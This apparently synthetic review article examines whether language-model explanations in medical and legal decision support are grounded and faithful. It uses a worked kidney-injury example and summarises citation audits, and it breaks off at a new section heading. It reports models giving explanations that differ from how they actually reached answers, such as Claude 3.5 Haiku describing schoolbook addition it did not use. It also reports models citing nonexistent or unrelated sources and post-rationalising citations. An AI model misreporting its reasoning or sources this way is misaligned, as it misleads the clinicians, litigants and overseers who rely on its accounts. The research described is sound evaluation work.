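# Grounding and Faithfulness of AI Explanations in High-Stakes Decision Support

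## What does it mean for an explanation to be grounded, and to be faithful?

A decision support system is software that gives a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Hospitals have used simple ones for years. NHS England (2014) told hospitals to install a standard program in their laboratory computers that checks blood results for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and reports a severity stage from 1 to 3. The doctor then decides what to do. Newer systems use a language model to answer broader questions. A doctor may ask which diagnosis fits a set of notes, a lawyer which precedent governs a dispute, a compliance officer whether a payment looks like money laundering, and a caseworker whether a family qualifies for a benefit.

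Decision-support systems usually show reasons along with a recommendation, and some people use those reasons to check the advice. *The rate of acute kidney injury (AKI) alert detection* describes a hospital system that shows a warning when staff open a patient's record, together with the indications for the diagnosis, so that they can see whether the warning is accurate. *Applications for detection of acute kidney injury using electronic medical records* reports that a group of specialists agreed an alert should prompt a clinical evaluation and not serve as a diagnosis, which only works if the clinician has something to evaluate. Other people need the reasons to contest a decision or review it later. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) considers the affected person who disputes an automated decision, and the developers and regulators who need a record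 of why the system made it.

These purposes don't all require the same kind of explanation. A doctor checking a diagnosis mostly needs the explanation to be grounded, meaning that its facts are in the patient's record. She weighs those facts herself, so how the software arrived at its suggestion may hardly matter to her. A family appealing the loss of a benefit needs the explanation to be faithful, meaning that the stated reason is the one that produced the decision. If the letter gives their savings as the reason but the real cause was their postcode, they can spend months proving that their savings are small without changing the decision.

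### Where the reasons come from

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes its answer one fragment at a time, and it writes its explanation by the same process. Herrewijnen and colleagues stress that the model has no separate log of how it reached its answer that it could consult when writing the explanation.

A model often writes its reasons before its answer, in step-by-step text called the chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side must be 13 cm, adds the three sides, and arrives at a perimeter of 30 cm. Writing out the steps often improves the answer, but that doesn't show that the steps are a transcript of the model's reasoning, even though they look very much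 like one.

Many decision support systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents, such as a patient's notes or a clinical guideline, and adds them to the model's input. The model then draws on these documents to answer and cites them. But it can also draw on its parametric memory, which is what it learned in training and stores in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A sentence in the answer may come from a fetched document, parametric memory, or both, and it looks the same in each case. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which models still classified the sentiment of a text after the experimenters removed every word that expressed sentiment.

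### Four properties

An explanation is grounded when the case data or the supplied sources support each statement in it. A true statement drawn from the model's training is still ungrounded if nothing in those materials supports it. An explanation is faithful when it names the factors that produced the answer, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a reader. Correctness refers to whether the recommendation is right for the case, not to the explanation.

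Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) deserve most of the credit for distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They took both terms from earlier work and objected that researchers kept conflating them. Suppose a developer trains a text generator on explanations written by people and attaches it to a separate model that makes the decisions. The output will read like good human reasons, but it may have nothing to do with how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with such an explanation, and believes that it reflects the model's reasoning. They write that an explanation that convinces the judge without being faithful may be the worst case.

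They concluded that nobody should measure faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations. People need explanations because they don't already understand how the model works, so they can only rate how sensible an explanation sounds. Comparing the model's reasons with an expert's has the same defect, because it rewards the model for citing the reasons it should have used. A model that makes bad decisions for bad reasons would score poorly on such a test, even if it reported those reasons accurately and was therefore perfectly faithful.

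An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to its answer. It actually highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users will soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions will improve, even though the highlights never show what influenced the model. Better decisions may be enough for a doctor checking a diagnosis, but such highlighting doesn't help an engineer who wants to repair the model or anyone who wants to appeal a decision.

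The confusion has continued since their paper. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025 and estimated that 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the written steps show the model's actual computation.

Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they combine, but not to narrate every internal operation. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any explanation would ever be strictly faithful, because explanations lose information when they simplify and because counterexamples are too easy to produce. They proposed a scale instead, on which an explanation could be faithful enough for a given use. A scale seems better, since language models' explanations do carry some useful information about how the models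 behave, which an all-or-nothing verdict would discard. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), these explanations helped other models predict the explaining model's behavior.

### One patient, four explanations

A constructed case shows how an explanation can have one of these properties without the other. A patient in intensive care has a CT scan, and the question is whether acute kidney injury followed within 48 hours, not whether the scan caused it. Healthy kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood, so a rising level is a warning sign. An injury is counted if creatinine after the scan is at least 0.3 mg/dL above the patient's baseline, or at least 1.5 times the baseline. This rule comes from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems on hospital records.

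The thresholds come from the 2012 guideline of KDIGO (Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes), a body that writes standards for kidney care. *Improving pediatric post-acute kidney injury care* gives the full definition, which requires the 0.3 rise to occur within 48 hours or the proportional rise within seven days, and adds a criterion for low urine output. The example doesn't depend on these numbers, which may change because a revised guideline with changed definitions has now been through public review, according to KDIGO's *Acute Kidney Injury*.

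The patient's baseline is 1.0 mg/dL, and the highest value in the two days after the scan is 1.4. The record also contains a billing code for acute kidney injury. The arithmetic is short:

1.4 − 1.0 = 0.4, which is above 0.3
1.4 ÷ 1.0 = 1.4, which is below 1.5

Either threshold is enough, so the rule gives "yes". Now take four versions of the case, in all of which the system answers "yes".

| Version | What the explanation cites | What drove the verdict | Grounded | Faithful | Correct |
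|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Creatinine of 1.0, then 1.4 | Those two values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (b) | Creatinine of 1.0, then 1.7 (the record has no 1.7) | Those two figures | No | Yes | Yes |
| (c) | Creatinine of 1.0, then 1.4 | The billing code | Yes | No | Yes |
| (d) | Creatinine of 1.0, then 1.4, in a patient on chronic dialysis | Those two values | Yes | Yes | No |

In version (b), the model made up a laboratory result and then reasoned from it. The explanation accurately describes this flawed process. The diagnosis is correct only by luck, because the true value of 1.4 also meets the threshold. If the true value had been 1.1, the same made-up result would have led to a false diagnosis. Even here, a doctor who copies the 1.7 into her notes puts a false number in the chart.

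Version (c) looks much better and is arguably more worrying. Hospitals assign billing codes for administrative purposes, often for a whole admission, so a code may not show whether the injury came before or after the scan. Here the code happened to agree with the blood results, but the next patient may have the code and a flat creatinine, and the system will output "yes" again. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) compare this kind of model to a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student does well in multiple-choice exams but gets it wrong when a patient's diagnosis depends on a subtle finding in the heart tracing.

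In version (d) every cited value is true and the model used all of them, but the explanation omits that the rule doesn't apply. A dialysis machine is doing the work of this patient's kidneys, so the creatinine level largely reflects when the last session took place. (A real dialysis patient would usually have a baseline far higher than 1.0; the figures stay the same here so that only one thing changes.) Under the criteria of Chatrath and colleagues, the right response is to abstain by saying that the thresholds can't settle the question. Developers of much simpler software know about this problem. NHS England let hospitals exclude their renal units from its kidney program so that it would not label dialysis patients as new cases of kidney injury.

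Versions (b), (c) and (d) each lack only one of the three properties, so having any two does not guarantee the third. An explanation can be grounded and faithful and still come with a wrong answer, which people tend to forget once they have learned to worry about unfaithful explanations.

Plausibility is separate from both groundedness and faithfulness. All four explanations are about equally convincing to someone without the chart, but a kidney specialist who knows the patient would reject (d) at once. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that plausibility depends on the reader's expertise, so a plausibility score means little unless one knows who gave it.

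Real systems are less clear-cut than the table. A model might give some weight to the creatinine and some to the code, and then mention only the creatinine. That explanation is partly faithful, and how serious the omission is depends on how often the code alone would change the verdict. Researchers also disagree to some extent about how to separate faithfulness from correctness. Barez and colleagues include soundness, meaning reasoning that meets proper standards such as logic or law, in their list of what makes a chain of thought faithful, but concede that it can't be a strict requirement because the model may itself reason badly. Version (d) is a good reason to leave soundness off the list, because the model reasoned badly there and the explanation shows exactly how, which is what someone investigating the error would want.

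### What a reader can detect

Anyone with the explanation and the record can catch the error in version (b) by looking for a creatinine of 1.7 and not finding one. This check is tedious, but it requires no access to the model and little medical knowledge.

A reader can also detect version (d) from the record, but it is harder. Every cited value matches the record, and nothing in the explanation suggests looking for dialysis. The reader has to check the rest of the chart and know that dialysis is an exception to the rule.

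Reading the explanation and the record cannot distinguish version (c) from version (a), because the records are identical and the explanations can match word for word. The versions differ in how the model would answer if the record were different, so testing for the difference requires changing the record. If someone deletes the billing code, the system in (a) still answers "yes", while the system in (c) loses its basis for the verdict. If they instead keep the code and lower the later creatinine to 1.0, (a) switches to "no" and (c) stays at "yes".

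Experiments like this assume that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jacovi and Goldberg found this assumption in much of the research, but Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that language models satisfy it. The same model can answer the same question differently on two runs, and even a missing comma can change the result. A single changed answer after one deletion is therefore weak evidence, and the tester needs to repeat the run and try harmless edits for comparison.

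Some explanations contain visible signs that they are unfaithful. Barez and colleagues describe chains of thought in which the model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, a few lines later without acknowledging the change. Similarly, an explanation for the kidney patient might state that the rise is 0.2 and then conclude that it meets the threshold of 0.3. A careful reader can tell that the written steps didn't produce the conclusion, but not what did.

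Barez and colleagues think that some shortcuts, at the other extreme, can be revealed only by examining the model's internals. When researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59, they found it combining something like a lookup table with ordinary addition. Asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn at school. The sum was right and the description was coherent, but the description did not match what the researchers had traced. A hospital that rents a model over the internet can delete a billing code and rerun the case, but it generally cannot do that kind of tracing.

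## How is grounding measured, and how well do current systems do?

A grounding check needs only the explanation and its sources, so researchers can check thousands of statements at a time, even when a company discloses nothing about how its system works.

Suppose that a system gives this answer about the kidney patient: her creatinine rose from 1.0 to 1.4 mg/dL within two days of the scan, a rise of that size counts as acute kidney injury under the KDIGO guideline, and her doctor should therefore stop her ibuprofen. A thorough check goes like this:

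1. Split the answer into claims. This one makes three, about the laboratory values, the rule and the ibuprofen.
2. Find the citation that goes with each claim.
3. Check that the cited source exists.
4. If the system quotes the source, check that the quoted words appear there.
5. Judge whether the cited passage supports the whole claim.

Looking up a source and matching a quotation are mostly mechanical. The other steps in measuring grounding involve choices that can greatly change the result. If the cited passages support the laboratory values and the rule but never mention ibuprofen, a checker that splits the sentence into three claims scores the answer at 67%, while one that treats the sentence as a single claim scores it at 0%.

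Citation scores also depend on how citations are paired with claims. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted a citation only toward the nearest claim before it. Under this rule, 49.6% of claims by GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that tends to put its citations at the end of an answer, had citations. When they let each citation count toward up to five preceding claims, the figure rose to 86.3% for the same answers.

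The checker also has to decide what kind of support a claim needs. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, separate documented findings from inferences and from general medical knowledge. Under their rubric, which they have not yet tested, a patient finding that is missing from the record is unsupported, however plausible. An inference may go beyond the record if it is clinically defensible and suitably qualified. So the chart must show that the kidney patient takes ibuprofen, but it doesn't have to contain the advice to stop.

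### Precision and recall

Rashkin and colleagues (2023) defined the field's standard for the last step, called "attributable to identified sources". A statement meets the standard if a reader of the source would accept it when prefaced by "according to this source". The standard doesn't require the source to be correct, so a dose copied from an obsolete guideline passes.

People can apply this standard, but they are slow and expensive. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, credit Gao and colleagues (2023) with the automatic version, a benchmark called ALCE. It gives the judging to an entailment model, which is a model that decides whether one text follows from another. ALCE scores citations with two numbers that most later work has kept in some form:

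citation recall = claims that their citations fully support ÷ all claims

citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

Suppose the kidney answer makes four claims: one for each of the two creatinine values, one for the rule, and one for the ibuprofen advice. It cites the laboratory report for each value and nothing for the rule. For the ibuprofen advice, it cites the guideline's definition of kidney injury, which doesn't discuss ibuprofen. Two of the four claims are fully supported, so recall is 50%. Two of the three citations support their claims, so precision is 67%.

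Precision and recall are each easy to inflate alone. A system can get perfect precision by citing a source only for its safest claim, and high recall by attaching the entire chart to every sentence, which leaves the doctor to do all the searching. Neither metric measures whether the model used the passage it cites.

### Fourteen models and four guidelines

Zhang and colleagues ran the whole sequence of checks on 14 models from six companies. They had a language model write 222 clinical questions from 74 subsections of four American guidelines, which covered high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. Another model picked the relevant sections for each question, and all 14 models received the same ones. The researchers told the models to answer in two or three short sentences and to put a short word-for-word quotation after each claim.

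The researchers acknowledge that these conditions are favourable. Every question had an answer in the guidelines, and the model that picked the sections found the one each question was based on about 92% of the time.

The researchers then counted how many claims passed each check, and called the result a claim funnel. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims and attached at least one accurate quotation to 645 of them (98.0%). The quotations supported at least part of the claim for 643 (97.7%), but the whole claim for only 244 (37.1%). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did about as well at quoting, but its quotations fully supported 75.6% of its claims.

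| Model | Claims | With an accurate quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

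The "fully supported" column measures a strict form of citation recall, because a claim also fails if its quotation is inaccurate. The software ignored trivial differences such as capitalization and dash style. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, failed on many claims because it left out citations or misquoted the guideline. Opus 5 rarely made either mistake, but its quotations contained too little to fully support what it had written.

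One of its claims was that a pregnant patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks to lower her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. The quotation supported the dose and purpose but didn't include the 12-week start, so a nurse who read only the quotation would have to take that detail on trust.

Of the 401 claims by Opus 5 that had an accurate quotation but not full support, 347 contained a detail that the quotation lacked. Another 40 overstated the strength of the recommendation, for example by changing "should" to "must". The remaining 14 widened the group of patients or presented an association as a cause. Overstating a recommendation seems worse than adding a detail missing from the quotation, since that detail may well appear a few lines later in the guideline.

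The missing details were often in the sections that Opus 5 had received. The researchers had a language model search those sections for words that would cover the details, and it found them for 316 of the 345 partly supported claims with this problem. Adding these to the original 244 gives 560 of 658, or 85.1%. If grounding means support from the sources supplied, 85.1% is the better estimate of how well grounded the answers were. The lower figure, 37.1%, is the share of claims that a reader could confirm from the quotations on the screen, which probably matters more to a busy clinician.

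The 85.1% may be somewhat too high. Software confirmed that the newly found words were in the guideline, but only the model that had found them judged that they filled the gap. The search also left out the 54 claims in which Opus 5 had exaggerated, which were more than half of the 98 claims that still lacked full support.

Sentence length explains some of the difference between the models. Opus 5 wrote long sentences, which contain more for a quotation to support. Its cited claims were fully supported 59.3% of the time when they were under 25 words and 28.1% of the time when they were 35 words or more. GPT-5.4's rates were higher at both lengths, at 81.0% and 72.1%.

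Scores also depended on the instructions. When the prompt asked for a passage that supports every point of the claim instead of a "short" passage, Opus 5 rose from 37.1% to 54.0% and GPT-5.4 from 75.6% to 88.2%. This took one changed line, which a hospital could also change in an afternoon. Chance had a smaller effect. In two repeat runs with the original instructions, Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2%. The gap between the two models remained in all of these variations, but 37.1% is not a fixed property of Opus 5.

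These figures don't clearly show whether medical citations have improved. The earlier baseline is SourceCheckup (Wu and colleagues, 2025), which audited the web sources that language models cite for medical questions. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) found that at least half of the responses lacked full support. But this figure counts whole responses, and a response lacks full support if even one of its claims is unsupported. If each claim had a 90% chance of support, independently of the others, a response with five claims would have full support only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). SourceCheckup's models also had to cite pages from the open web, whereas Zhang's were given the right guidelines.

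### Real papers that do not support the claim

When a system searches for its own sources, it can also cite the wrong document, or one that doesn't exist. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) tested three open-weight models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) as research agents with ten biomedical search tools. Researchers have not settled the questions it uses, such as whether treatments that target the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease, so there is no answer key and no expected reference for a model to repeat.

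Of the agents' 4,863 citations, only about 35 (0.7%) pointed to papers that don't exist. An LLM judge read the titles and abstracts of the rest and decided that 15.9% didn't support the claim they were cited for. In one case, a model put the efficacy of an mRNA vaccine against symptomatic COVID-19 at about 91% and cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right and the model named the correct trial in its text, so the only error was the identifier in the citation.

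A reader who clicks on that citation reaches a real journal article, and many readers would check no further. Jeong hypothesizes that such citations do more harm than invented ones because people trust them more.

The 15.9% excludes citations to papers that support only part of a claim. The judge put 46.7% of citations in that group and found full support in 37.4%, so more than 60% would fail by the strict standard that Zhang and colleagues used. But a second judge from a different company judged only 10.6% of citations to be to the wrong paper, and people without medical expertise who checked a sample also flagged fewer than the main judge had, so the true rate could easily be several points lower than 15.9%. The measured rate ranged from 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4 to 20.2% for Qwen3.6, except for GLM-5.1, which had a rate of 56.7% but only 97 citations to judge.

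Jeong's audit also found problems in reference answers that a language model had written for the questions. Nearly all the papers cited in them were real, but LLM judges estimated that about 74% of those citations did not support the claim. Using these answers to grade other models would have rewarded them for repeating the mistakes.

Even checking whether a source exists takes care. In Jeong's first pass, the software counted a paper as missing whenever a database refused a request because of a rate limit, which inflated the count of invented citations more than tenfold.

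Invented sources are more common when systems cite web addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to open the pages cited by ten models and research agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If a page didn't open, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses failed to open, and 3% to 13% neither opened nor had an archived copy. Pages in that second group probably never existed, though the archive may have missed some real ones.

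Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent had the worst rate, 13.3%, and cited the most web addresses, an average of 113 per question, so a long list of sources doesn't show that a system is careful. In a second set of questions, from experts in 32 fields, 17.4% of the addresses Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited in healthcare and medicine failed to open, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. The healthcare and medicine figure was 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

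This problem has a simple fix. Rao and colleagues wrote a small program that tests whether a web address opens, and let three models use it to check their citations before answering. The share of addresses that failed to open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two models. The program couldn't classify between 10% and 20% of the addresses, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. It also doesn't check what a page says, so the eye study would have passed.

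### Legal research tools

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. Legal publishers responded with tools that retrieve real cases from their own databases and base their answers on them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three legal research tools for hallucinations: Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They asked each tool 202 questions and reviewed the answers themselves. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. The journal version, *Hallucination-Free* (2025),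 reports the same range for hallucinations.

Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or is "misgrounded", meaning that it is correct but the source it cites doesn't support it. In their hypothetical example, an answer correctly says that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They call an answer with no citation "ungrounded" and count it as incomplete, because it makes no false assertion about a source. Their headline hallucination rate combines false and misgrounded answers, so it doesn't measure how often citations are bad.

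They also use "grounded" in a legal sense that is stricter than the one used so far. By their definition, a case from the wrong jurisdiction doesn't ground a legal answer, even if the tool fetched the case and summarised it correctly. The same answer would count as grounded under the usual computer science definition, because the source supplied supports the text. Their definition seems more useful for legal work, because a faithful summary of a rule doesn't help a lawyer if the rule doesn't bind the court.

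A working link does not guarantee a correct answer. In one exchange, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool returned a real case with a real citation, but a different judge had written the opinion. The answer met LexisNexis's promise about linked citations only in the narrow sense that the cited case was real.

The 2024 figures are out of date because the products have changed since. The test was also harder than typical legal research, because it included questions about overruled cases and questions built on false premises. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the results for these reasons. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test on the current Lexis and Westlaw products.

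The closest thing to a retest is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which put 200 research questions from American law firms to three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had produced them. The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%, so a specialised database made almost no difference to accuracy. It did help with citations, where the legal products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT for quality. All four AI products scored higher than the lawyers overall.

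These results provide little information about the two dominant publishers. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders are all missing, and Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took the test and then kept its results private. Companies that expect poor scores have an incentive to withhold them, so the published scores probably overstate the industry's performance. The citation grade also rates how strong and sufficient the sources are for the whole answer rather than for each claim.

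Anecdotal evidence suggests that the big publishers' tools still misreport cases. A public defender in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) describes asking the Westlaw and Lexis tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tools might give a reasonable-sounding answer but cite a case that doesn't contain what they attribute to it. LLRX reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions that a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. These accounts don't give an error rate, but they show that the problem didn't end with the 2024 versions.

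Models also still cite invented cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 citations. The rate of invented or mismatched cases fell from around 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so each brief takes longer to check. One public tracker, cited in *Commit or Abstain?*, lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Those counts reflect growing use and closer scrutiny as well as the error rate.

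Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could do the checking. They planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and added incorrect case summaries written by language models. GPT-5, with access to legal search tools, caught 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines errors caught with false alarms, was 55.0%. This implies that only about 41% of its warnings were justified. It was weakest on wrong page numbers, catching 52.8%, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. A clerk using such a tool would still have a lot to read, but far less than without it.

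### Can the graders be trusted?

The legal researchers mostly read the answers themselves. The medical figures on support depend on language models as judges, so any errors in their judgments affect the figures.

Zhang and colleagues checked their judge against two co-authors, who labelled 70 claim-quotation pairs without seeing its verdicts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The judge's kappa was 0.86 with one co-author and 0.81 with the other, about the same as the co-authors' kappa with each other (0.85).

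The judge was probably a little harsh, since its disagreements with the two people leaned that way. Both people accepted all 30 of the claims that it had rated fully supported, and they also rated as fully supported four or five of the 30 that it had rated partly supported. If the same held for all of Opus 5's claims, its rate of full support would rise from 37.1% to roughly 45% or 47%, although thirty cases from a mix of models are weak evidence for such a correction. Grok 4.3 was a harsher judge, and using it lowered the share of Opus 5's cited claims with full support from 37.8% to 29.6%.

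Jeong's two language-model judges look less reliable. They agreed with each other fairly well (kappa 0.76), but agreement in the human spot-check was only 0.29 or 0.51. The human checkers weren't medical experts, so it is unclear whether they or the models were wrong.

Ding and colleagues found the same pattern in a broader test. They had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 answer sentences from a collection in which people had already judged whether the cited evidence supported each sentence. Kappa was 0.83 between the two models, but only about 0.47 between the models and the human labels. In one part of the collection, the models agreed almost perfectly with each other but still differed from the people. A second LLM judge is therefore weak confirmation of the first, since both may make the same mistakes. This makes it somewhat less reassuring that Jeong's second judge also found many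 wrong papers.

Cheaper tools than LLM judges have a different weakness. Ding and colleagues tested eight automatic scorers on four datasets that all pose the same question, whether the cited evidence supports a sentence in a generated answer. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a scorer ranks a supported sentence above an unsupported one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Three of the eight show the problem:

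| Scorer | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose entailment model | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning between words) | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| MiniCheck (built to check claims against documents) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

None of the eight scorers stayed close to the best on all four datasets. The entailment model was the best on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but close to useless on LFQA, which has long answers. BERTScore did the reverse. A developer who chose the entailment model for its score on short claims and then used it to compute citation recall for long answers would get almost meaningless numbers.

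Answer length doesn't fully explain the collapse, because the same entailment model did best on another set of long answers, with a score of 0.80. The evidence in that set consists of short quotations, whereas LFQA's passages run to about 320 words, so long evidence may be the cause. Ding and colleagues couldn't determine whether it was.

Choosing a scorer by its average on past datasets does not solve the problem. When the researchers picked the scorer with the best average on three datasets and applied it to the fourth, it scored on average 0.17 below the best available choice, a larger shortfall than from using the erratic entailment model on every dataset. MiniCheck was the safest single choice of the eight. Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge avoided the collapses, scoring between 0.73 and 0.92, but it cost about 100 times as much and returned no usable score for 15% of the items.

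The ExpertQA column is the most worrying for anyone in medicine or law, because its questions come from specialists in many professional fields. The best of the eight scorers reached only 0.62 on ExpertQA.

Ding and colleagues recommend labelling a sample of one's own cases by hand and choosing the scorer that agrees best with those labels. For a hospital, this means having clinicians check the system's answers against patients' charts. None of the datasets in the audit contains patients' charts, so a scorer's good results on them don't replace the clinicians' check.

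## Did the system use the source it cites?

Suppose the system tells the doctor that a creatinine rise of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours counts as acute kidney injury, and cites the page of the KDIGO guideline that gives this threshold. The citation passes every check in the previous section, because the page exists and supports the whole claim. But the model may have written the threshold from what it learned in training and then picked the page because it gave the same number, and the doctor would see the same sentence and citation as if the model had used the page.

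The difference matters when the source changes. If the hospital loads a revised guideline with a different threshold, a model that reads the threshold from the guideline will change its answer, but a model that answers from memory will keep giving 0.3 and may well cite the new edition for it.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. They call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also causally influenced the statement. They call it post-rationalised if the model answers from memory and then looks for a passage that fits. In their example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and it can cite a passage that states this or one that praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model answered from memory, it might cite the first passage,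 which would look perfect, or the second, just because it contains the word "Berlin".

Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents to cite. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design. Systems that receive the documents first and write the answer and citations together could cite the documents they used, though this isn't guaranteed.

A post-rationalised citation misleads because readers take it as a sign that the evidence led to the answer. For example, a search might return five passages, four of which contradict what the model remembers, and the model might give the remembered answer and cite the fifth. The fact that it cited a passage is almost no evidence for the answer, since it would have given the same answer anyway. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, go further and argue that the passage itself can't confirm the answer.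 That seems too strong. If somebody reads the cited page of the KDIGO guideline, it is good evidence about the KDIGO threshold, however the model came to cite it.

### Moving a citation with a few words

To tell the two kinds of citation apart, Wallat and colleagues changed the input to Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They gave it real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. A model that cites passages for their content should not cite one just because it contains a stray phrase.

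When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, Command R+ cited the doctored passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else. The 57% figure is the source of the often-repeated claim that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised, but it measures how often one model cited relevant doctored passages in this test, not the share of its ordinary citations that are post-rationalised.

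In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open-weight model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still available.

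As a control, they also ran the same passages without the planted words. The control casts doubt on the 55% figure. A model that already cites a passage for one sentence will probably cite it again with or without the planted words, so a high rate may have little to do with them. The 57% figure doesn't have this problem, because those passages start out uncited.

The Qwen model followed the bait for 14.0% of claims on the same collection of questions and under the same condition that gave 57% for Command R+. The rates were 14.8% and 9.1% on two other Wikipedia-based collections, and 2.9% on one built from general web pages. "About one in seven" is therefore a fair summary for two of the four collections. Khan and Bhuyan scored more strictly, counting a citation only if it was attached to the matching sentence, but relaxing this rule raised the 14.0% only to 17.8%. They also kept the cases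 where the phrase did not reappear, which lowers the rate somewhat. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences between the models and how they format citations.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading of these results. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the doctored passage did contain the claim's words, so citing it could be a clumsy way of following that instruction. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. It doesn't fit the Ledger case well, because the planted words there weren't a complete sentence.

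### Changing a date

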